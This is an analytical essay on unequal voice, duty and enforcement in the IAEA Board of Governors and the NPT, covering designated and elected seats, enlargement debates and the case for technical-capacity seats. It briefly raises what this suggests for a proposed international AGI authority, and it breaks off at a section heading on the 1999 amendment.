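# Unequal voice in the IAEA Board of Governors, the two-tier nonproliferation order, and what they suggest for an international AGI authority

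## The agency, the treaty and three kinds of inequality

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna, promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. According to CNN's *Nuclear Power/IAEA Fast Facts*, it had 181 member states in December 2025 and employs about 2,500 people. Its best-known work is inspection under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which leaves five states with their nuclear weapons and commits all other parties not to acquire any. The treaty sets the duties, the agency checks that states meet them, its Board of Governors judges whether a state has broken them, and the UN Security Council can enforce them.

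Critics have called this arrangement unequal since before it was set up. They have meant several different things by "unequal", and answering one complaint often doesn't address another.

### An agency older than its treaty

*A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026), a history of the negotiations over the Board, begins with the failure of the Atomic Energy Commission that the UN General Assembly set up in 1946. Its members argued for six years over how much inspectors should see and measure, and the UN dissolved it in 1952. The next year, in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the General Assembly, President Eisenhower proposed an agency that would share out nuclear material for peaceful purposes. The United States drafted a charter with seven other states and sent it to the Soviet Union in July 1955. Twelve states reworked the draft in Washington in the first half of 1956, and 86 states debated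 the result in New York that autumn. The charter, called the Statute, came into force on 29 July 1957.

The drafters meant the IAEA to be more a supplier than a police force. Article II of its Statute tells the agency to spread the benefits of atomic energy and to ensure, so far as it can, that its own assistance does not serve any military purpose. Safeguards, the accounting and inspections used to check this, therefore applied to material and equipment that came through the agency, and to other activities only if the states concerned asked. A country that received no agency assistance and did not request safeguards did not have to accept inspections. The agency's 1965 safeguards system, which appears with its 1966 and 1968 extensions in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), also came before the NPT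 took effect.

Two bodies govern the agency. The General Conference, where every member state has one vote, meets once a year. It approves the budget and the admission of new members, elects part of the Board, and may discuss anything within the Statute's scope. The Board of Governors has 35 member states and does most of the governing. It appoints the Director General, subject to the Conference's approval, and supervises the staff. Some of its seats go to the states most advanced in nuclear technology, and the rest rotate by region.

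Article IV of the Statute nonetheless bases the agency on "the sovereign equality of all its members", and several governments noticed the tension early. Mayhew found that Denmark objected to one category of reserved seats as "a new division of nations into groups of unequal status". In 1956, India's delegate warned that a Board dominated by a few industrial countries would produce "a colonial situation as bad or worse than any" before it.

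### What the treaty asks of its parties

The NPT opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and took effect in 1970. It added a general promise not to acquire the bomb and a duty to let inspectors check on that promise, both of which the Statute lacked. The text in *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five that qualify are the United States, Russia as successor to the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state. India, Pakistan and North Korea all tested weapons after the cut-off, so none of them could join as a nuclear-weapon state, whatever the size of its arsenal.

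Under Article I, the five agree not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone and not to help a non-nuclear-weapon state get them. Under Article II, the non-nuclear-weapon states agree not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons. Under Article III, they also accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in all their peaceful activities, which the treaty does not require of the five.

Other articles apply to every party. Article IV affirms an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. Article VI commits all parties, including the five nuclear-weapon states, to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament, but sets no deadline. The treaty had an initial term of 25 years, and in May 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely.

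Safeguards resemble an audit. A state declares its nuclear material, and the agency checks the declaration against what inspectors find on site and against other information to judge whether the material has stayed in peaceful use (Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*). In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states. Agreements with 182 of them covered all nuclear material, by Nuclear Engineering International's count. The five nuclear-weapon states had volunteered certain civilian facilities for safeguards, and India, Israel and Pakistan, which have never joined the NPT, accepted safeguards only on particular items.

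Sometimes the agency cannot reach a conclusion. The EU noted "with grave concern" that this had happened in 2025 with material previously declared at several Iranian facilities (EEAS, *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)*, 2026).

### From a finding to the Security Council

The NPT has no enforcement clause. It mentions the Security Council only in its withdrawal provision, which requires a party that wants to leave to give the Council and the other parties three months' notice and its reasons. The consequences for a state that breaks its safeguards agreement depend mainly on the IAEA Statute, which is older than the treaty.

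Under Article XII, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. The Board decides, by a simple majority of those voting, whether a breach has occurred. If it finds one, it calls on the state to remedy it and reports the breach to all member states, the Security Council and the General Assembly. The General Conference has no say in this. Article V lets it approve the agency's reports to the UN, except reports of non-compliance. Article III has a looser provision requiring the agency to notify the Security Council of any question within the Council's competence, so a case could arguably reach the Council without a formal finding.

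The agency's own penalties are mild. The Board can cut off assistance and ask for the return of materials, and the General Conference can, on the Board's recommendation, suspend a persistent violator's membership privileges. These measures would hurt a country that relied on the agency for its fuel but would hardly affect one that makes its own.

Serious coercion, such as binding sanctions, is up to the Security Council, where five of the fifteen members have permanent seats and vetoes. The same five are the NPT's nuclear-weapon states, although neither status confers the other. The effect of a Board report therefore varies widely. After the Board reported Iran in 2006, the Council ordered the country to halt certain nuclear activities and imposed sanctions when it refused. The Board did not report Iran again until September 2026 (Murphy, 2026). This time Russia and China voted against, and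 the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) judged Council action unlikely.

Many of the states on the less favoured side of these arrangements coordinate through the Non-Aligned Movement (NAM), which has 121 members according to NTI's *Non-Aligned Movement (NAM)*. It held its first summit in Belgrade in 1961, largely on the initiative of Yugoslavia's president, Josip Broz Tito, and brought together states that wanted to join neither the American nor the Soviet camp. It has no constitution or permanent secretariat. The chair rotates, and members decide by consensus, which for them means substantial agreement, not unanimity.

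The movement presses for the total elimination of nuclear weapons, criticises the five for disarming slowly, and defends the right to peaceful nuclear energy. None of the five belongs to it, but its members include three other nuclear-armed states, India, Pakistan and North Korea.

### Voice, duty and enforcement

Unequal voice is inequality in who sits and votes in an institution's decision-making bodies. Unequal duty is inequality in what the rules require, especially who must renounce weapons and who must admit inspectors. Unequal enforcement is inequality in whose violations the Board reports and whom the Security Council then punishes. Legal texts are enough to show who votes and who owes what. Unequal enforcement is harder to establish because it requires a record of cases and a judgement about which cases are alike.

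In its early years, the IAEA gave states unequal voice but held them to the same duties. From 1957 the states most advanced in nuclear technology had reserved places on the Board, yet the Statute did not single out any class of states for inspection. Safeguards applied to the material supplied through the agency, and every state that received it had to account for it in the same way and faced the same procedure for a breach. The burden still fell unevenly in practice, because the buyers were bound to be mostly less advanced countries. The NPT later introduced a formal distinction between kinds of state.

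The parties to the NPT had an equal say in whether to extend it, although the treaty imposes different duties on nuclear-weapon states and the rest. Article X left the decision to a majority of the parties, each counting once, so each of the five nuclear-weapon states had no more weight than the smallest island state. An amendment, by contrast, needs the approval of all five, and of every party that sits on the IAEA Board on the day the proposal circulates. A Board seat therefore carries some power over the treaty as well as over the agency.

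Enforcement can be unequal even among states with the same votes and the same obligations, as the agency's rule on unpaid contributions illustrates. A member that owes two years' contributions or more loses its vote. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that one Board member did not vote on Iran in September 2026 because it was in arrears. The General Conference may waive the penalty if it accepts that the failure to pay was beyond the member's control. The rule covers every member, and each member in good standing has one vote on the waiver. If the Conference excused one debtor but refused another whose excuse was just as good, enforcement would be unequal without any fault in the voting rule or the payment rule.

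The same separation appears among individual states. Energy News Africa's *IAEA Elects New Members To Its Governing Board* (2025) lists France, Germany and India as members of the 2025–26 Board, but not Iran.

| State | On the 2025–26 Board | Position under the NPT | What the IAEA may inspect | Security Council veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Yes | Nuclear-weapon state | Facilities France has offered | Yes |
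| Germany | Yes | Non-nuclear-weapon state | All nuclear material in peaceful use | No |
| India | Yes | Not a party | Particular items | No |
| Iran | No | Non-nuclear-weapon state | All nuclear material in peaceful use | No |

Germany and Iran accepted the same basic duties, but Germany had a vote on that Board on Iran's compliance and Iran did not. France and Germany each had one vote but had very different obligations at home. India helped judge whether other states were keeping agreements required by a treaty that India refuses to sign.

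These distinctions matter most when considering remedies. Adding seats to the Board would give more countries a voice but would not change any safeguards agreement. Inspecting French reactors as thoroughly as German ones would narrow the gap in duty, but countries without a seat would still have no voice on the Board. Neither reform would stop a majority from pursuing an adversary's breach while overlooking a friend's.

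Different complaints also need different evidence. When Iran's ambassador called the September 2026 resolution a "political tool", the complaint was about unequal enforcement. Supporting it would require finding comparable breaches that the Board let pass. The number of seats held by developing countries would not settle it.

The inequalities do affect one another. States with seats on the Board decide which breaches to report, and each permanent member of the Security Council can block sanctions on itself or on a friend. Less obviously, unequal duties also lead to unequal enforcement. The five nuclear-weapon states never undertook to place all their nuclear material under safeguards, so even an impartial Board would have far fewer occasions to find them in breach. Their absence from a list of reported states would therefore be weak evidence of favouritism by the Board, since it would mostly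 reflect their lighter duties under the treaty.

Some proposals for governing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across intellectual work, would create an international authority to license, inspect or run its development, often modeled on the IAEA. Would such an authority entrench a divide between states that can build the most advanced AI and states that cannot, and would that divide be in voice, duty or enforcement?

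## Designated and elected seats on the Board

Unequal voice is the easiest of the three inequalities to check, because Article VI of the Statute sets out how a state gets onto the Board.

### Two ways onto the Board

The IAEA Statute divides the world into eight areas: North America, Latin America, Western Europe, Eastern Europe, Africa, the Middle East and South Asia, South East Asia and the Pacific, and the Far East. At least sixty days before the General Conference meets, the Board designates the ten member states "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy". Producing source materials, chiefly uranium and thorium, counts towards this, so a country can strengthen its claim by mining as well as by building reactors. If an area has none of the ten, the Board adds the most advanced member state in that area.

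A designated seat lasts a year, and the Board can give it to the same state again. The current holders vote on who gets the seats next. The General Conference has no vote on them and receives a one-page notice, such as the IAEA's *Election of Members of the Board of Governors* (2025), in which the Board "desires to inform" it of the choice.

In practice the formula produces thirteen designated seats, though that number appears nowhere in the Statute. The total could range from ten, if the ten most advanced states covered all eight areas and left no gaps to fill, to seventeen, if all ten were in one area. The Board does not identify which states are among the ten and which are designated for their area. Mayhew found that it drew this distinction only once, for the first Board in 1957.

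The General Conference then elects 22 members for two-year terms, eleven each September. Twenty of these seats have fixed quotas: five for Latin America, four each for Western Europe and Africa, three for Eastern Europe, two for the Middle East and South Asia, and one each for South East Asia and the Pacific and for the Far East. The other two are "floating" seats. One can go to the Middle East and South Asia, South East Asia and the Pacific, or the Far East. The other can go to Africa, the Middle East and South Asia, or South East Asia and the Pacific. North America has no elected seats, but both its members, the United States and Canada, already hold designated ones.

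An elected state cannot stand again as soon as its term ends. But the bar applies only to re-election "in the same category", so a state can move directly from an elected seat to a designated one.

The whole Conference formally chooses the elected members, but each area group usually decides among its own members whose turn it is. This arrangement came under strain in 2025, when Kazakhstan, which had spent three decades trying to join a group, announced that it would run against the Philippines for the Far East seat. After intensive bargaining, much of it in the plenary hall, the Philippines got the seat and the Far East group later admitted Kazakhstan.

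Twelve other member states still belonged to no area in September 2026. They can vote in the General Conference but cannot be elected to the Board, and no group is obliged to admit them. The clause on the ten most advanced states does not mention area, so a state with no area could in theory be designated if it ranked among those ten.

### The Board of 2026–27

Daily Trust's *West Africa* (2026) lists all the Board's members after the election of 17 September 2026 and identifies the eleven states elected that day. Another eleven, elected in September 2025, serve until 2027 (IAEA, 2025). The remaining thirteen must therefore be the designated members.

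The ratios in the last column are estimates, because no official list assigns the agency's members to areas. They come from sorting the 181 members by geography and leaving out the twelve that have no area.

| Area | Designated | Elected | Members per elected seat (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | Canada, United States | None | No elected seats |
| Latin America | Argentina | Brazil, Chile, Honduras, Mexico, Peru | 6 |
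| Western Europe | France, Germany, Italy, United Kingdom | Belgium, Greece, Portugal, Sweden | 6 |
| Eastern Europe | Russia | Lithuania, Romania, Slovakia | 8 |
| Africa | South Africa | Angola, Niger, Nigeria, Togo | 12 to 13 |
| Middle East and South Asia | India | Jordan, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia | 6, pooled with the next area |
| South East Asia and the Pacific | Australia | Malaysia, New Zealand | 6, pooled with the area above |
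| Far East | China, Japan | Philippines | 7 or more |

Both floating seats have gone to Asia and the Pacific this time, one to the Middle East and South Asia and one to South East Asia and the Pacific. Africa, with about 50 members, has only its four guaranteed seats. Even with a floating seat, it would have ten members for each elected seat, more than any other area.

Counting the designated seats widens the gap. Western Europe has roughly 25 members and eight seats on the Board, or about one seat for every three members. Africa has five seats, or one for every ten members.

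The ratios also give a rough idea of how long a state has to wait for a seat. If Africa's 49 or so members other than South Africa shared its four elected seats equally, each would serve two years in about every 24. In 1977 Pakistan complained that the average interval was over nine years for Africa and for the Middle East and South Asia, compared with less than six elsewhere. Africa's membership has since doubled from 25, but its quota is still four.

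Areas don't have to divide their seats equally among their member states. Saudi Arabia won elections in 2019, 2022 and 2025, with one year off the Board after each of the first two terms, so by September 2027 it will have served six years out of eight.

### Weapons and designated seats

The Statute never mentions nuclear weapons. It refers to "military purpose" and, once, to disarmament, but possessing a bomb does not affect a state's eligibility for a seat. Yet all five of the NPT's nuclear-weapon states hold designated seats, as does India, which is outside the treaty.

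The record of designated seats doesn't fit very well with the suspicion that the technical criterion is a pretext for seating the nuclear powers. France had a designated seat on the first Board in 1957, more than two years before its first nuclear test, and India had one seventeen years before its first test. China tested a weapon in 1964 but didn't take a designated seat until 1984, the year it joined the agency. Seven of the thirteen states now in designated seats have no nuclear weapons. Pakistan has nuclear weapons but sits on the Board only for elected terms, the latest of which ended in September 2026.

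In 1969 Pakistan proposed making explicit the link between nuclear weapons and permanent seats on the Board. Its delegation argued that if the Board had to have permanent seats, only the nuclear-weapon states could claim them. Few other states supported the idea.

A common cause better explains the overlap. A country that can build a bomb has usually also built reactors and fuel plants and trained a corps of nuclear scientists, all of which the criterion rewards. Whatever the cause, the five states that the NPT excuses from giving up nuclear weapons all help to judge on the Board, every year, whether other states have kept their promise to give them up.

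### How the Board votes

Each Board member has one vote, and none has a veto. A quorum is two-thirds of the members, or 24 of the 35. Setting the amount of the budget requires a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. Almost everything else, including a finding of non-compliance, requires a simple majority. The Board can also decide, by a simple majority, to require two-thirds for other kinds of question.

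Members "present and voting" are those that vote yes or no, so abstentions are not counted. A resolution needs 18 votes in favour if all 35 members vote, but only 13 if ten abstain. A government that dislikes a resolution but abstains therefore makes it easier to pass than if it had voted no.

These rules give the two groups of states different kinds of voting power. When all 35 members vote, the thirteen designated states cannot pass anything alone, since even a simple majority requires 18 votes and therefore five elected members. The 22 elected states could outvote all thirteen on a finding of non-compliance. With all 35 voting, the budget needs 24 votes, two more than the elected states have, so the designated states could block it if they voted together. In 1985, during one of many rounds of talks on enlarging the Board, Belgium said no reform had a chance unless it kept a "blocking third".

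Blocs of designated or elected members are mostly hypothetical. The designated states include the United States, Russia, China and India, which have often wanted different things from the Board. Elected members such as Belgium and Sweden may have more in common with Germany than with Niger. Counting seats by type shows what the rules make possible, but it is a poor way to predict a particular vote.

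The Board prefers to decide by consensus rather than by vote. The chair consults members until none objects strongly enough to stop the decision. In 1987, the United States argued against a 44-member Board, warning that consensus would be harder to reach, that the chair would come under more pressure, and that members would depend more on bargaining between the Board's three broad political groupings.

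When the Board seeks consensus, a small state's objection can count for more than its one vote in 35, because the chair has an incentive to satisfy the objector. But an impatient majority can still call a vote, as happened over Iran, so an objector's leverage depends on how much the other members want to avoid one.

### What only the Board can do

The Statute's detailed provisions mostly favour the Board over the General Conference, although many governments thought during the drafting that the Conference should be the higher body. Article VI gives the Board authority "to carry out the functions of the Agency", subject to its responsibilities to the Conference.

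Only the Board can find and report non-compliance. It also has the sole power to approve safeguards agreements and the publication of the agency's safety standards, according to the IAEA's *Board of Governors*. It approves agency projects and decides how much nuclear material to accept from members.

On many other matters, the Board acts first and the Conference makes the final decision. This is how the Agency chooses a Director General, suspends a persistent violator, and admits new members, who need the Board's recommendation. If the Conference objects to a budget, it can return the draft with recommendations, and the Board then submits another. The Conference can therefore reject much of what the Board proposes, but it cannot put its own choice in place.

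The Conference can also ask the Board for reports and send it recommendations, but it cannot order the Board to follow them.

Amending the Statute is the main exception. Any member may propose an amendment. The Board may comment on it, but the Conference can approve it without the Board's agreement, by two-thirds of those present and voting. The amendment takes effect once two-thirds of all members have accepted it under their own constitutional procedures. In 1970 the Soviet Union objected that the Board was entitled only to submit observations on proposed amendments and should not present one of them as the only one worth considering. No state can veto an amendment either, whereas each of the five permanent members of the Security Council can block a change to the UN Charter.

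The designated states cannot legally stop other members from rewriting Article VI. But an amendment needs votes from two-thirds of the membership and then formal acceptance by two-thirds, and the difficulty of getting both benefits the designated states. A 1999 amendment to enlarge the Board to 43 seats won the vote but still lacks enough acceptances.

### From 23 seats to 35

Members have changed the Board's size three times. Egypt gave the membership figures for 1957, 1963 and 1973 during a later debate on enlargement.

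| Board from | Designated seats | Elected seats | Total | Agency members | Share of members on the Board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 13 | 10 | 23 | 60 | 38% |
| 1963 | 13 | 12 | 25 | 75 | 33% |
| 1973 | 12 | 22 | 34 | 103 | 33% |
| 1984 | 13 | 22 | 35 | 181 in December 2025 | 19% in December 2025 |

The first change to the Board's elected seats concerned Africa and the Middle East, which then formed a single area. South Africa's delegation recalled an unwritten understanding from the drafting talks that the area would get a second elected seat, one of three that the Statute did not assign to any area. In the first election, in 1957, Egypt won the area's guaranteed seat, and Morocco, the area's other candidate, lost. Complaints followed, and in 1961 the General Conference approved two more elected seats.

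The same Conference then declined to elect the African candidate. India's governor called this "somewhat amazing, to put it mildly". As a stopgap, the United Kingdom suggested that two African states take part in the Board's work with all the rights of members except the vote. A few governors described that as "second-class membership", but none voted against it. The 1962 Conference again elected no African state, and Ghana and Tunisia then took their places as observers. The amendment came into force in February 1963.

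The NPT prompted the next, much larger enlargement. Non-nuclear-weapon states were about to accept inspections under the treaty, and at a UN conference in 1968 they asked for a Board that reflected a broader range of developing countries. Two years of argument produced five rival amendments but no recommendation from the Board. In 1970 the General Conference approved the Western-backed text over Soviet opposition, by 54 votes to 9 with 13 abstentions. The amendment came into force in June 1973, making Africa a separate area and raising the number of elected seats from 12 to 22.

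Designated states were a majority of the Board until 1973 and have been little more than a third of it since, which is a real shift in voting power. The 1970 amendment also reduced the number of designated seats by one, but it raised the number for the most advanced states, which the Board could renew every year, from ten to twelve. It abolished three other designated seats, for uranium producers and suppliers of technical assistance, whose holders could not keep them two years in a row.

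The last change came in 1984, when China was joining the agency and the Board agreed "unanimously and even without any discussion" to recommend a thirteenth designated seat for it. The Conference approved the amendment that year, and China has sat on the Board since then, although the amendment did not formally come into force until 1990.

By then, developing countries had been asking for more elected seats for seven years without success. Pakistan pointed out that members had failed to agree on even a modest increase for Africa and for the Middle East and South Asia. Canada questioned whether members should reopen the issue of elected seats so soon after adding a designated one.

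The agency has added members ever since, while the Board has stayed at 35 seats. A state's chance of serving on the Board in any given year has roughly halved since 1957.

### A vote and a permanent place

Designated and elected members of the Board have formally equal votes, so Togo's counts as much as Japan's. The inequality lies in which states get onto the Board and how long they stay. Togo will leave in September 2027, while Japan will almost certainly remain. Designated seats give states continuous voice, meaning a vote that they keep year after year.

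Few states are regularly designated to the Board. The IAEA's *Election of Members to the Board of Governors* (2019) lists thirteen designated states. Eleven of them have continued to appear in later notices and hold designated seats again for 2026–27: Australia, Canada, China, France, Germany, India, Japan, Russia, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. The other two seats go to different states over time.

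One of these designated seats goes to Latin America, and Argentina and Brazil take turns holding it. When Argentina holds it, Brazil takes one of the area's elected seats, and they swap after two years. They swapped in 2020, 2022, 2024 and 2026. The bar on re-election never applies to either country, because each changes category every time. Both therefore stay on the Board continuously with only one designated seat between them. They also always occupy one of Latin America's five elected seats, which leaves four for the area's other 30 or so members.

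The other moving seat belongs to Western Europe. Belgium held it in 2024–25, according to the IAEA's *Election of Members of the Board of Governors* (2024), followed by the Netherlands and then Italy. These countries appear to be taking turns, since their ranking in nuclear technology is unlikely to have changed every year. This seat, too, can extend a country's stay on the Board. Switzerland won an elected term in 2020 and moved into the designated seat in 2022, and Italy has just done the same after an elected term that began in 2024.

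All ten states that sat on the first Board as the most advanced in the world or in their area are also on the 2026–27 Board, seven decades later, with nine in designated seats and Brazil in an elected one. This does not prove that all ten served continuously, and the African Group did shut South Africa out during apartheid. Still, the United States referred to "11 de facto permanent members" as early as 1969.

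States without a seat on the Board can still take some part in its discussions. In the Board debates recorded in the IAEA's *Article VI of the Statute* (1999), Finland spoke for the European Union, Ecuador for Latin America and the Caribbean, and Libya for the African Group, although none of the three was on the Board at the time. After 1988 non-members could also attend the Board's committees on technical assistance and on the budget. A group's spokesman may carry some weight, but non-members cannot vote, or hold up a consensus by threatening to vote.

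An elected state serves for two years, and the Board normally meets five times a year, so the state gets about ten regular meetings. Its diplomats may need several of those to learn a complicated inspection file. A state with a designated seat can keep people on the same file for a decade, and can promise other governments how it will vote next year. It also takes part every summer in choosing the next designated states. The influence this adds is difficult to measure, and a well-prepared elected member can certainly matter more than a passive designated one. But safeguards disputes tend to be long. Twenty years passed between the Board's two reports on Iran to the Security Council.

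## Should technical capacity earn a seat?

About a dozen states sit on the Board year after year because of what their nuclear industries can do. The case for this arrangement has three premises:

1. The agency needs nuclear material, money and expertise, and a few advanced states have most of them.
2. Those states will hold back unless they can count on a say in how the agency uses what they give.
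3. A small executive works better than a large one, so the Board cannot seat every member.

If all three are true, the Board has to ration its seats and reserve some for the advanced states. Opponents answer that members with equal legal standing deserve an equal chance of a seat, and that states bound by the Board's decisions should share in making them.

### What the suppliers could ask for

The first American draft of the Statute, in 1955, explicitly tied most Board seats to nuclear production and contributions. According to Mayhew, it proposed a Board of sixteen, with five seats for the most important contributors of technical assistance and nuclear material, five for other leading producers and contributors, and only six for states elected by the General Conference. In the same round of talks, Burma feared a "monopoly" and Denmark complained about groups of unequal status. Egypt wanted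 countries that claimed superiority in atomic energy to prove it. Belgium, then one of the main producers of source material, replied that without the producers "there would be no Agency", and that they should have seats by right.

Belgium was claiming both that the agency depended on producers and that producers deserved representation. In 1977, Niger used the second claim against the United States, which had argued that technical advancement and financial support should count alongside geography. Niger answered that Africa, the Middle East and South Asia included the principal uranium producers and that it would be absurd if they could not make themselves heard. Bangladesh remarked that the Americans had discovered "a new definition of equitable geographical distribution".

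The claim about dependence is factual, and the facts have changed. The drafters of 1956 expected the agency to distribute nuclear material, which it could get only from states that had some. By 1977 Belgium itself pointed out that the agency's priorities had moved from promoting nuclear energy towards non-proliferation. Inspection requires budgets, laboratories and trained people more than uranium. Advanced states still provide much of this, so the first premise still holds, although the agency now depends on them for different resources.

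The second premise, that they would hold back without assured seats, is the hardest to test, because nobody has taken the seats away. The Board created a place for China as China was joining, which fits the premise, though China might have joined anyway. Other cases fit less well. In 1970, for example, the Soviet Union warned that upsetting the Board's political balance could discourage states from joining the NPT. The General Conference outvoted the Soviet Union, but it stayed in the agency.

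Ukraine and South Korea are better evidence, since they have large nuclear industries and no assured seats. According to the IAEA's record of a 1994 Board debate, Ukraine's delegate said the country had 14 nuclear power plants in operation and ranked seventh or eighth in the world in nuclear electricity generation. The next year, five delegations backed a plan that included two more seats for the most advanced states, on the understanding that Ukraine and South Korea would fill them. The plan failed, and both countries have remained IAEA members.

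States like these have their own reasons to stay. They want inspectors in their neighbours' plants, and they would lose that influence by leaving. A weaker form of the premise is more plausible, in which a government that felt ignored might remain a member but cut its voluntary contributions or stop lending its experts. That possibility is a reason to give large contributors some regular influence, but not much of a reason to guarantee them a seat every year for seven decades.

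### How large an executive can be

In 1986 Italy, Belgium, Spain and Sweden, later joined by Portugal, proposed a 44-member Board. The United States circulated a paper opposing the proposal, and the five sponsors wrote a reply. Both papers appear in the IAEA's *Revision of Article VI of the Statute as a Whole*, a report to the 1987 General Conference.

The American paper raised concerns about consensus and the strain on the chair. It also warned that a Board of that size would start to behave like a legislature and so take authority from the General Conference, which some members already thought was losing influence. It further warned that meetings would run about a third longer, dates would be harder to set, and costs would rise slightly.

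The five sponsors denied that the Board had ever been merely an executive committee. They pointed out that it chose some of its own members and could report a state to the Security Council, and they argued that a body with such powers should reflect the whole membership. They also expected a larger Board to make the chair's job easier, because members would build agreement in open technical meetings and rely less on slow private consultations.

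That last hope looks optimistic, since a larger Board would not oblige its members to stop bargaining in private. But the sponsors had the stronger argument on principle, because convenience becomes a weaker reason for excluding a state as the body gains more power over it.

The American forecast can also be checked against an earlier enlargement. In 1973 the Board grew from 25 members to 34, an increase of 36 per cent, whereas going from 35 to 44 would have been an increase of 26 per cent. Fourteen years after the 1973 enlargement, the American paper still described consensus as the "fundamental character" of the Board's decisions, so another nine members would probably not have wrecked it. The same cannot be said of the African Group's 1995 proposal, recorded in the IAEA's *Amendment of Article VI of the Statute* (1995), that the Board should have a third as many members as the agency.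 Today that would mean about 60 seats.

Governments also disagreed about what made a Board effective. In the 1994 debate, Russia's delegate called 35 members the optimum and saw no reason to think a larger Board would solve problems better. Egypt's delegate argued that a larger Board would win wider acceptance for its decisions. Both could be right, since a small Board may decide faster but have more trouble getting the Agency's other 146 members to respect its decisions.

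The 44-seat plan was only partly a bid for equality. Africa would have gained three guaranteed elected seats, and the Middle East and South Asia two. But three of the four new designated seats would have gone to Western Europe, raising its total from eight to eleven, a quarter of the Board. All five sponsors were West European states without a regular seat, and the technical criterion made them the obvious candidates for the new ones.

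### The claim of those who must comply

The IAEA has 181 members and its Board has 35 seats, so sovereign equality cannot mean a seat for every member at once. It could mean an equal chance of a seat over time, through strict rotation or even a lottery, and either would keep the Board small. The need for a small Board therefore does not justify permanent seats. The case for designated seats has to rest on the advanced states' contributions and on what those states would do without a guaranteed seat.

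In 1956 India warned of a new "colonial situation" in which some countries would make decisions that others had to live with, an objection that went beyond equal status. At the time, the others were mainly states that had asked for the agency's help. Once the NPT took effect, they were all the states that had given up nuclear weapons under it. The Philippines observed in 1977 that the drafters could not have foreseen how far the treaty's safeguards would reach. In 1988 its delegate said that ranking the members of a body open to every state "could not be justified".

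So since 1957, being bound by the agency's rules has become a stronger argument for a seat, and supplying material has become a weaker one. But the rules bind some countries more than others. A country with enrichment plants and dozens of reactors has far more at stake in a safeguards rule than one whose only nuclear activity is a hospital's radiotherapy unit. The five sponsors of the 44-seat plan made this point about Western Europe, where decisions on safety, waste and inspection had large effects. By that standard, Germany and Japan have strong claims to frequent seats. The five nuclear-weapon states have a weaker claim than either on inspection, because they choose which of their facilities to open to inspectors.

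A state's view of designated seats seems to depend a good deal on whether it has one. India, which gave the warning in 1956, held a designated seat by 1957. In 1969, as Mayhew found, it welcomed the view that geography had to be combined with the need for advanced states to take part "directly and continuously", though this does not refute its earlier warning.

Some governments wanted to allocate seats by possession of nuclear weapons instead of technical advancement. Pakistan proposed in 1969 to reserve permanent seats for the nuclear-weapon states, and the United Arab Republic (Egypt) proposed setting aside four seats for those states other than China. Neither proposer had nuclear weapons. In 1995 the head of the Philippines' nuclear research institute argued that the ability to build weapons should not count at all, since the agency's business was peaceful use. Whatever its other faults,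 the weapons test is much easier to apply than a test of which states are "most advanced", because it depends only on whether a state exploded a device before the NPT's cut-off date.

### Six measures and no touchstone

In 1969 the United States spoke of "11 de facto permanent members" of the Board, but there was no agreed measure for choosing those eleven. In 1982 Spain proposed giving designated seats to the states with the greatest nuclear generating capacity, based on figures the agency had verified, and increasing the number of seats as the membership grew. Twenty states would have qualified in 1983 and 23 by 1987.

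An informal working group under a Brazilian chair took up the wider question in 1988, at the General Conference's request. It met nine times and described six ways of apportioning the Board's seats:

- by the number of member states in each area
- by population
- by the development of nuclear power
- by nuclear research capability
- by production of source material
- by assessed financial contribution

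These did not lead to one answer because counting members favours Africa, counting people favours Asia, and counting contributions favours rich countries. The group concluded that making any single factor the "touchstone" was futile. The General Conference responded in the IAEA's *Revision of Article VI of the Statute as a Whole* (1988) by asking for another working group.

The group's conclusion rules out any single factor, but a weighted mixture of several might still work. Experts from interested states spent 1995 to 1997 trying to produce one. Their list, reprinted by the IAEA, had seven headings and dozens of indicators, such as the number of power reactors, the tonnes of spent fuel reprocessed in a year and the number of researchers with doctorates. Members disagreed about two headings, which were marked with question marks: financial contributions to the agency, and safeguards and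 non-proliferation, which included membership of the NPT. The list as a whole had fair support, but members could not agree on the weights.

In the 1994 debate, France's delegate said that technological advancement could not be assessed "purely in mathematical terms", and that trying to define it precisely might produce unexpected results. The present Board shows what those results could be. Germany closed its last power reactors in 2023, Italy shut down its own in 1990, and Australia never built any, yet all three hold designated seats for 2026–27. If countries were ranked by nuclear generating capacity, all three would lose those seats, while South Korea and Ukraine would have a strong case for designation. Giving enough weight to uranium mining and research would improve Australia's position again. Governments probably never settled on a set of weights because each could work out whom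 a given set would favour.

The criterion may also be becoming outdated. The IAEA's *Revision of Article VI of the Statute as a Whole* (1991) includes the report of a later working group, in which one participant noted that several countries no longer saw nuclear power as a viable option. For those countries, advancement in the technology might stop being a relevant reason to designate any member.

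In 1999 the Board finally approved the experts' list as a flexible guideline, but only for use after a pending amendment to Article VI took effect. The Board still designates members without the list.

Despite these failures, technical capacity still matters, because a Board with no member that had ever run an enrichment plant would be a poor judge of one. But there are other ways to get technically capable states onto the Board, the simplest being to let elected members stand for immediate re-election, as five African and Asian states proposed in 1977. A country that others valued for its expertise could then keep its seat by winning votes every two years. The United States and Canada opposed the change. Developing countries objected that the bar on immediate re-election treated elected members worse than designated ones, and that no other international organisation had such a rule.

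Some smaller states have defended the bar. In 1994 Switzerland said that the bar guaranteed turnover and that without it some countries might become semi-permanent members. Hungary thought that lifting it would hurt small countries' chances of being elected. Some states would stay on the Board for years under this system, as they do now, but the whole membership would elect them and could vote them out.

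### The amendment of 1999

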